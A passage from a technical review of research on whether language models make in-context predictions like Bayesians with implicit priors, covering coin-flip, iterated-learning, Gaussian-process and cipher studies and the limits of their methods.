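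The method's main assumption is that the network's predictions are exchangeable or become so over a long rollout. For Markov chains, the assumption is that they are Markov-exchangeable and recurrent. Aswadi and colleagues did not verify this assumption for their networks, or any condition that would imply it, such as the martingale property for data like coin flips. They mention positive results for a weaker condition on a small coin-flip network, but they know of no similar set of weaker conditions for Markov chains.

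When the recovered distribution matches a known reference, they regard the match as sufficient confirmation. This argument can't be applied to a language model, because no reference exists for one. They say it is unknown whether the method transfers to language models.

### What a corpus leaves undetermined

Knowing a language model's entire training corpus would not be enough to determine its implicit prior. In the regression experiments, the researchers know every training task, but the implicit prior also depends on network size, weight decay and training length. If two networks train on the same 64 tasks but stop at different times, one can resemble ridge regression and the other the memorising predictor. Two language models trained on the same text could differ in the same way.

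Text also has no known counterpart to the specified prior. When a regression network generalises beyond its training tasks, researchers can check whether it has learned the normal distribution those tasks were drawn from. Raventós and colleagues note that it is unclear how to divide a text corpus into tasks or measure their diversity. Translation from English into French occurs many times on the web, while a particular puzzle may occur once. A language model might therefore rely on memorised tasks for one prompt and a more general rule for another, but we can't determine from the regression results which prompts lead to which.

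PFNs usually receive a new task with every dataset, so memorising earlier tasks barely helps, and the empirical prior approaches the specified one as training continues. Raventós and colleagues point out that several earlier regression studies also drew new coefficients for every sequence. The evidence from those studies that transformers approximate the specified prior therefore applies more directly to PFNs than to networks that reuse a limited set of tasks.

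A PFN's implicit prior can still differ from the specified one because of the approximation errors described earlier. Systems that train on a fixed collection of real tables, such as TabDPT, have a finite set of tasks, so they could in principle specialise in those tables as the regression networks did. Researchers have to estimate a language model's implicit prior from its behaviour because they can't get it from the designers' choices or the corpus.

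## Predicting a language model from an estimated prior

Suppose a language model gives heads a probability of 0.60 before any flips and 0.68 after one head. A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior implies forecasts of *a* / (*a* + *b*) and (*a* + 1) / (*a* + *b* + 1), which equal 0.60 and 0.68 only if *a* is 2.4 and *b* is 1.6. Beta(2.4, 1.6) therefore fits the model exactly, but the fit is circular because we chose the prior's two parameters to match those two forecasts. Some Beta prior would fit any other pair in which the forecast rises after heads.

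We can test the estimate only on forecasts that we didn't use for the fit. The table gives the predictions of Beta(2.4, 1.6) for further records, alongside those of the recency rule, the earlier program that moves its forecast a fifth of the way towards each new outcome and matches no prior over the coin's bias. Here the recency rule starts at 0.60.

| Record | Forecast of heads from Beta(2.4, 1.6) | Forecast of heads from the recency rule |
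|---|---|---|
| No flips | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Heads | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Tails | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Heads, heads | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Heads, tails | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Tails, heads | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| 20 heads in a row | 0.93 | 0.995 |

The forecast after one tail is 0.48 in both columns. Any prior over the coin's bias would give the same number once the forecasts of 0.60 and 0.68 are fixed, because the martingale property requires that 0.60 × 0.68 + 0.40 × 0.48 = 0.60. The forecast after two heads depends on the shape of the prior, and priors outside the Beta family allow anything from 0.68 to 0.77. A model that gives 0.73 after two heads supports the Beta prior over some other priors, but provides little support for it over the recency rule. Long runs distinguish the Beta prior from the recency rule much better.

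A prior explains a model's behaviour if, once estimated on some prompts and held fixed, it predicts the model's forecasts on other prompts better than non-Bayesian rules do. Wurgaft and colleagues applied a similar standard to small networks when they fitted their equation to some training settings and tested it on others. Most studies of language models have met only part of this standard.

### Coin flips

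In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave several open models 50 differently worded prompts about a coin flip, such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", and compared the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" as the next word. Every model favoured heads. When the prompt stated how often the coin lands heads, this had little effect on the models without instruction tuning, which still gave heads a probability of about 60 to 80%. The instruction-tuned versions did somewhat better, especially when the prompt stated 0% or 100%.

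Actual flips in the prompt had a larger effect. Three flips moved the forecasts considerably closer to the coin's true bias, although some error remained after 100. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models update much as a Bayesian would, and that most of the deviation comes from poor priors.

The researchers' closest look at the updates supports a different rule, in which older flips count for less. They used sequences of 100 flips in which the probability of heads was 0.75 for the first 50 and 0.25 for the rest. They started from a Beta prior and multiplied both *a* and *b* by a factor γ before adding each new flip, so γ = 1 is ordinary Bayesian updating and a smaller γ discounts older flips more. Ordinary updating didn't explain the forecasts, but a smaller γ fitted some of them almost perfectly.

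After many flips, this discounted update moves the forecast a fraction 1 − γ of the way towards each new outcome, so with γ = 0.8 it becomes the recency rule in the table above. The fitted values of γ imply large swings in the forecast. The last column below gives the forecast's standard deviation for each γ over a long series of fair-coin flips. For a Bayesian with a uniform prior, the standard deviation is about 0.05 after 100 flips and continues to shrink.

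| Model | Fitted γ | Weight on the latest flip | Implied standard deviation for a fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 51% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-2-2B, instruction-tuned | 0.31 | 69% | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 12% | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.47 | 53% | 0.30 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 31% | 0.21 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.91 | 9% | 0.11 |

No prior over a fixed bias gives old flips less weight than new ones. But the coin in these sequences did change halfway, and a Bayesian who thought that possible would also discount old flips. One could separate the two explanations by holding γ fixed and predicting the same model's forecasts on flips of a single coin. A strong discount can't be universal. Qwen2.5-7B came within about 0.02 bits of the exact forecast after 256 symbols, and it would have lost roughly ten times as much with γ near 0.5.

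*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) later tested larger models, using seven instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families with 3 to 70 billion parameters. It gave them 100 flips of coins with biases of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and compared their forecasts with those from a uniform prior. All the models' forecasts generally moved in the right direction, but those of the smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5, and those of the larger models often went too far towards 0 or 1.

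A broader or narrower Beta prior can't easily explain the overshooting. A Beta forecast always lies between the prior's mean and the observed frequency, so with a prior mean near 0.5 it can't exceed 0.75 after 75 heads in 100 flips. Other priors can produce higher forecasts. For example, if the prior allows only coins with biases of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, each equally likely, the forecast is 0.89 after 75 heads. But it is 0.50 after 70 heads, so this prior predicts an abrupt jump between 70 and 75 heads. Unless the language model's forecasts are checked for that jump, the three-coin prior only restates the overshooting in Bayesian terms.

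Samanta and colleagues also tested whether a model's beliefs about a latent task agree with its predictions. They gave models up to 50 film ratings by a user of one of four types, then asked for probabilities for the user's type and for the user's rating of another film. A Bayesian would forecast the rating by averaging the forecasts for each type, weighted by the type probabilities. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but their rating predictions didn't reliably improve. Telling a model to assume the type it had just judged most likely sometimes improved its rating predictions, which suggests that its unprompted forecast hadn't made full use of that judgement. If so, the type probabilities a model reports are not the posterior it uses to predict ratings.

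### Iterated in-context learning

A single forecast reveals only the average of a prior. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, tried to recover the whole distribution from GPT-4 with a method that psychologists use on people. For the lifespans of men, it works as follows:

1. Tell the model a man's current age and ask for his total lifespan.
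2. Draw a new age uniformly between 1 and the model's answer, as if someone had met this man at a random moment of his life.
3. Give the model the new age in a fresh prompt, and repeat until the distribution of answers stops changing.

The procedure is Gibbs sampling, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo. Suppose that the model samples its answer *h* from its posterior p(*h* | *d*), where *d* is the data in the prompt, and that the researcher generates data from the same likelihood p(*d* | *h*) that the model assumes. If one answer follows the prior, then the answer and the data generated from it have the joint distribution p(*h*)p(*d* | *h*). Drawing a new answer from p(*h* | *d*) leaves this joint distribution unchanged, so the new answer also follows the prior. As long as any answer can eventually lead to any other, the chain approaches the prior from every starting point.

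Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each task. For everyday quantities such as lifespans, film earnings and cake baking times, GPT-4's most common answers matched those from earlier experiments with people. The distributions sometimes differed, most clearly for the lengths of pharaohs' reigns, which people overestimate and GPT-4 estimated more accurately. The researchers made these comparisons by eye because they had the human results only as published plots. For questions without a known answer, the method gave median dates of 2042 for superhuman AI and 2050 for a colony on Mars.

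The researchers tested one of the recovered priors on new judgements. GPT-4 read how many DNA fragments had an active gene with and without exposure to a protein, and estimated the strength of two causes, the protein and the background. If the background activates the gene with probability 0.3 and the protein independently does so with probability 0.5, an exposed gene is active with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.65. In other versions of the task, the protein suppresses the gene instead. The iterated chains had always used 16 exposed and 16 unexposed fragments. The researchers then kept the recovered prior fixed and collected new judgements with groups of 8, 16 or 32 fragments. They compared these judgements with the posterior means under the recovered prior, a uniform prior and a "sparse and strong" prior, which favours a single strong cause.

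| Prior | Correlation, activating protein | Typical error, activating protein | Correlation, suppressing protein | Typical error, suppressing protein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered from GPT-4 | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| Uniform | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Sparse and strong | 0.79 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.29 |

The typical error is the root-mean-square difference on a scale from 0 to 1. The recovered prior did best on three of the four measures, but its advantage over the uniform prior was small, and all three priors left large errors. Each prior was part of a Bayesian model, so we can't tell from this test whether a simple non-Bayesian rule, such as subtracting one observed frequency from the other, would have predicted GPT-4 just as well.

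The method assumes that the model samples its answers from a posterior, and Zhu and Griffiths name this assumption as the key limitation. They set the temperature to 1 so that GPT-4 sampled from its own output probabilities, but those probabilities needn't be a posterior. In the coin-flip task, each prompt reported ten flips and asked GPT-4 to estimate the probability of heads by imagining another 100. The answer set the bias for the next ten flips. Over 12 steps, most answers moved close to 0 or 1. The researchers interpret this as a U-shaped prior, like the one found in people, but that interpretation depends on the sampling assumption.

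A forecaster with a uniform prior can produce the same pattern. After *k* heads in ten flips, her posterior is Beta(*k* + 1, 11 − *k*). The chain's result depends on which feature of that posterior she reports.

| What the forecaster reports | Distribution of answers after many steps | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample from the posterior | Uniform, the same as her prior | 0.29 |
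| The posterior mean, (*k* + 1)/12 | Concentrated around 0.5 | 0.22 |
| The most probable value, *k*/10 | Only 0 and 1 | 0.50 |

In the last case, each step copies the observed frequency with sampling noise. Once ten flips all land the same way, all later flips do too. About 60% of chains that start from a fair coin get stuck at 0 or 1 within 12 steps. GPT-4's answers to the coin question are therefore what we would expect from a model that repeats the frequency in its prompt. Zhu and Griffiths did not test the coin prior on new judgements, because ten flips outweigh most priors.

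### Checking Bayes' rule in AutoElicit

If researchers can estimate both a prior and a posterior from a model's predictions, they can check whether Bayes' rule turns one into the other. Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025), in *AutoElicit*, did this with GPT-3.5-turbo on medical prediction tasks. They described a task to the model, such as predicting the progression of diabetes from a patient's measurements, and instructed it to predict like a linear model. The method then has four steps:

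1. Ask for predictions on 25 randomly generated patients, without any real examples, and find the linear coefficients that best fit the answers.
2. Repeat this five times for each of 100 rewordings of the task. The resulting sets of coefficients are treated as samples from the model's in-context prior.
3. Add 25 labelled examples to the prompt and repeat both steps to obtain samples from the in-context posterior.
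4. Apply Bayes' rule to the estimated prior and the same 25 examples, and compare the result with the in-context posterior.

The final step comes close to the held-out standard, since the researchers freeze the prior before they predict how GPT-3.5-turbo will respond to data. In three of the five datasets, the test failed mainly because the model didn't reliably follow the instruction to predict linearly. In the other two, the calculated posterior agreed well with the in-context one for diabetes but not for heart disease, so Bayes' rule held in one dataset of five. The model is also several years old.

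Even in the diabetes result, the spread of the coefficients represents uncertainty about the task only if the model settles on one set of coefficients and uses it for all 25 patients. A Bayesian who predicted each patient's outcome from the average of her prior would return the same coefficients every time, so her estimated uncertainty would be zero however uncertain she was. As with the coin chains, the estimate assumes that the model samples rather than averages.

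Capstick and colleagues also prompted the models directly for a prior. For each measurement, the model gave a best guess of the coefficient and a standard deviation, and the researchers combined the answers from 100 rewordings of the prompt. These priors differed from the ones they had estimated from GPT-3.5-turbo's predictions. The distance between the two ranged from 0.15 to 0.39 across five datasets, on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (maximum difference). The priors estimated from predictions were often centred near zero, as they would be if the model had little information about which measurements matter.

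The stated priors were still useful for statistics. With few labelled examples, ordinary linear models were more accurate using these priors than using a vague one. In a study of urinary tract infections in people with dementia, the stated priors let the linear model reach good accuracy more than six months earlier. This is evidence that language models contain relevant medical knowledge and can express it as distributions. But a prior can improve another statistical model without describing how the language model itself makes predictions.

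### Functions from known Gaussian processes

The coin has only one unknown number. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) used a much richer latent task, a function drawn from a Gaussian process. Its kernel sets how strongly the function's values at two inputs are correlated, and a length scale sets how far the correlation extends. A squared-exponential kernel gives very smooth functions, while a Matérn-½ kernel gives jagged ones. The models received up to 49 noisy input–output pairs as text and had to predict the output for a new input.

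The researchers compared the models' errors with two references. The lower one is the error of Gaussian-process regression with the kernel that generated the data, which gives the best possible predictions when its prior is correct. The upper one is the expected error of a nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the output of the closest input seen so far. With more examples, the errors of three Qwen-3 models approached the lower reference and were well below the upper one. The models with 14 and 32 billion parameters did about equally well, and both did better than the one with 8 billion. Other model families did worse. Among the Llama models, only the one with 70 billion parameters sometimes beat the nearest-neighbour rule.

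The upper reference, the nearest-neighbour rule, may be too easy to beat. According to the paper, the functions and the noise each have a variance of 0.001, so always answering 0 gives an average error of 0.036. The nearest-neighbour rule matches that error at best, when the neighbour has exactly the same input, because the neighbour's noise adds to the noise in the new output. A model could therefore beat the rule without learning anything about the function. The paper's later analysis uses Gaussian processes with a variance of 1. If the functions had that scale too, the nearest-neighbour rule would be much harder to beat.

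On functions with a short length scale, the Qwen models had lower errors than Gaussian-process regression after a few examples. No method can have a lower average error than the exact Bayesian prediction, so either the difference was due to chance or the regression was not exact. Low errors alone don't identify a prior, because many methods that average nearby points would have similar errors on smooth functions.

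Akata and colleagues therefore estimated the models' preferences among functions. For each prediction, they calculated the posterior predictive distribution under several kernels and the log-likelihood of the model's answer under each. For functions of one variable, the answers were most likely under the jagged Matérn-½ kernel and least likely under the squared-exponential kernel. For functions of three or four variables, the order reversed. People, by contrast, generally seem to expect smooth functions.

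The researchers then tested whether the method could recover a known kernel. They replaced the language model with a Gaussian process that used the squared-exponential kernel, but the method still favoured Matérn-½. They attribute this to the wider predictive distributions of jagged kernels, which penalise misses less. For example, if the predictive standard deviation is 0.1 under the smooth kernel and 0.3 under the jagged one, an answer 0.3 away from both means has about 18 times the density under the jagged kernel.

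Width can't be the whole explanation, though. If the process that scored the answers had been identical to the one that produced them, the squared-exponential kernel would have scored highest on average, because samples from a distribution have their highest expected log-likelihood under that distribution. So some other setting, such as the variance, must have differed between the two. The results for language models have the same problem, because nobody knows the models' variance and noise. When the researchers added a variance term fitted to the data, the models' answers became more likely under smoother kernels in some cases, but the preference for short length scales remained. The evidence for an inherent preference for jagged functions is therefore weak. The researchers also did not use the inferred kernel to predict answers on new functions.

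### Priors set by the prompt

A prompt usually contains other text before the data, and a Bayesian would treat that text as evidence too. So far we have ignored this by assuming that a language model has one prior for coins and one for functions. In *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026) built a controlled version of a prompt with earlier evidence. They trained a small GPT-2-style transformer on contexts with 20 complete datasets followed by the start of another. Each dataset comes from its own linear rule with eight coefficients. Within one context, all the coefficients are normally distributed around a shared value μ with a variance of 1, and μ is drawn uniformly between −8 and 8 for each context.

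The earlier datasets reveal μ, and therefore the prior for the last dataset, but not its rule, because their coefficients are different. The correct forecast thus depends on the earlier datasets as well as on the last dataset's own examples. Suppose there is only one coefficient, the noise has a variance of 0.25, as in the experiment, and the last dataset so far contains a single example with *x* = 1 and *y* = 3. If the earlier slopes were around 5, the posterior mean of the new slope is (5 + 4 × 3) / 5, or 3.4. If they were around −5, it is (−5 + 4 × 3) / 5, or 1.4. Without earlier datasets, it is about 3.0.

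The trained network closely matched a hierarchical Bayesian calculation, which infers μ from the earlier datasets before it predicts the last one. For values of μ in the training range, the network's KL divergence from the exact forecast was negligible. For values outside that range, the network did better than the hierarchical calculation when the last dataset had few examples. The calculation uses a prior that rules such values out, so the network must have departed from the exact posterior to do better. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the network extrapolates to new priors.

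Like language models, the network uses positional information and a causal mask, so these features don't prevent earlier context from setting a prior. The experiment gives a good reason to expect a language model's prior to differ between prompts, although it doesn't establish that context sets the prior when language models process ordinary text. A story about a magician's coin and a story about a referee's coin should lead to different forecasts after the same three flips, even for a Bayesian whose overall prior never changes.

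This makes the circularity worse. If each prompt may have its own prior, and researchers estimate it from the forecasts on that prompt, they can explain almost any forecasts. They can avoid this by keeping the wording fixed, estimating the prior from some records of flips, and using it to predict the forecasts for other records. A more ambitious test would predict how a change in the wording shifts the prior. Gupta and colleagues' experiments suggest that this would be difficult, since the models largely ignored an explicit statement of the coin's bias, which should have affected a Bayesian's prior more than any other sentence.

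### Rewording

An estimated prior should stay the same when a prompt changes in ways that carry no information about the data, such as rewording. Evidence on this is limited because most of these studies averaged over wordings. Gupta and colleagues found that every model favoured heads on average across 50 wordings, so the bias towards heads isn't specific to one sentence. Capstick and colleagues pooled their 100 task descriptions into one distribution, so its spread combines the model's uncertainty about the coefficients with its sensitivity to wording. A Bayesian calculation would treat all of that spread as uncertainty that data can reduce.

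The forecasts also depend on how the flips are presented. Samanta and colleagues gave the models the same flips either all in one prompt or one at a time over a conversation. Forecasts differed visibly between the two formats for smaller models, and less for larger ones. In the conversations, a model's earlier replies stayed in the context, where they could affect its forecasts as if they were evidence, although a Bayesian who already had all the flips would learn nothing from her own comments on them. A prior estimated from one format may therefore fail to predict forecasts in the other, at least for small models.

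Zhu and Griffiths varied the story rather than the phrasing, repeating the causal task with four other cover stories, including one about machines that detect a special kind of pencil lead. The recovered priors again resembled those of people who had read the same stories. This supports the method's general reliability, but the comparison was visual, and people's priors may reasonably differ between proteins and pencils. The numerical test on new judgements used only the protein story. None of these studies estimated a prior under one wording and used it, unchanged, to predict forecasts under a paraphrase, which would be the most direct test of whether the prior is a property of the model or of the prompt.

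### Text frequency

Training gives a language model at least one strong prior, over which strings of text are likely. McCoy and colleagues argued in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) that this prior affects tasks where it is irrelevant. One of their tasks is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. Anyone who knows the shift can decode any message exactly, however unusual. But GPT-4 decoded common sentences more accurately than rare ones. When its answer was far from correct, it was often a well-known saying, such as "We are what we repeatedly do."

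The errors look like those that Bayesian inference would produce with an unreliable decoder. Suppose the network's decoding favours the correct sentence over a famous saying by 20 to 1, but the saying is 1,000 times as common in text. The posterior odds then favour the saying by 50 to 1. If the decoding were exact, the saying would have a likelihood of zero, and its frequency wouldn't matter. On this account, a sentence's frequency in text should matter less as a model decodes more reliably.

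Prompting a model to work step by step makes it more reliable at decoding shift ciphers. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024), GPT-4 got almost nothing right at most shifts when it answered directly, and 32% on average when it wrote out its reasoning. OpenAI's o1, which was trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering, did much better. But its accuracy still depended on the probability of the answer, ranging from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable, according to *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). It showed the same effect in three other tasks, such as reversing a list of words, and generally used more tokens when the answer was improbable.

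These experiments meet the first half of the held-out standard better than most. The researchers measured separately from the task how probable a string is, and in several tasks this measure predicted which answers the models would get wrong. It predicted the direction of the effect but not its size. A non-Bayesian explanation also predicts that direction, because a network with more practice writing common sentences would make fewer mistakes on them. o1 dates from 2024, so current reasoning models may show a much weaker effect.

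### Post-training

The results for o1 suggest that a preference from pretraining can persist through extensive reinforcement learning. Post-training does seem to change how a model learns from its context, though not in a consistent direction. Gupta and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning generally makes models discount old flips more. Their fitted γ fell in two of the three pairs of models, Gemma and Llama, but rose for Mistral.

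Akata and colleagues tried to change the prior of Qwen-3 models by training small add-on matrices in each layer on functions drawn from a squared-exponential kernel with a length scale of 8. They trained one group of models by supervised fine-tuning on the correct outputs and another by reinforcement learning, with a reward that fell as the absolute error of the answer rose. Both methods moved the models' errors on new smooth functions closer to those of Gaussian-process regression. The table gives the average log-likelihood of the models' answers under the training kernel after 2,000 training steps.

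| Model and functions tested | Before | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, smooth | −6,390 | −3,830 | −3,990 |
| 8 billion parameters, jagged | −5,030 | −5,980 | −3,780 |
| 14 billion parameters, smooth | −3,500 | −3,690 | −3,320 |
| 14 billion parameters, jagged | −3,310 | −5,750 | −3,220 |

Reinforcement learning raised the log-likelihood in every row, while fine-tuning raised it only for the smaller model on smooth functions. Akata and colleagues see this as evidence that fine-tuning memorises the training functions and reinforcement learning generalises better.

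The numbers don't establish that either method gave the models the new prior. If a Gaussian process with this kernel sampled its own answers, their average log-likelihood would be above −1.5. Magnitudes in the thousands mean that some answers were almost impossible under the kernel. A few very bad answers can dominate such an average, so an improvement may only mean that the model makes fewer wild guesses. The researchers offer a similar explanation for Llama-3.1-8B, whose answers became more likely under all the kernels after training.

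Reinforcement learning of this kind may also change the model's answers without changing its prior. If the reward falls with the absolute error, the best answer is the median of the posterior predictive distribution rather than a random sample from it. A model that learned to give the median would make better predictions from the same prior. But iterated in-context learning would then recover a distribution narrower than the prior, because the method treats every answer as a sample. To find out whether post-training has changed a model's prior, researchers would first have to establish how the model turns its posterior into an answer before and after the training.
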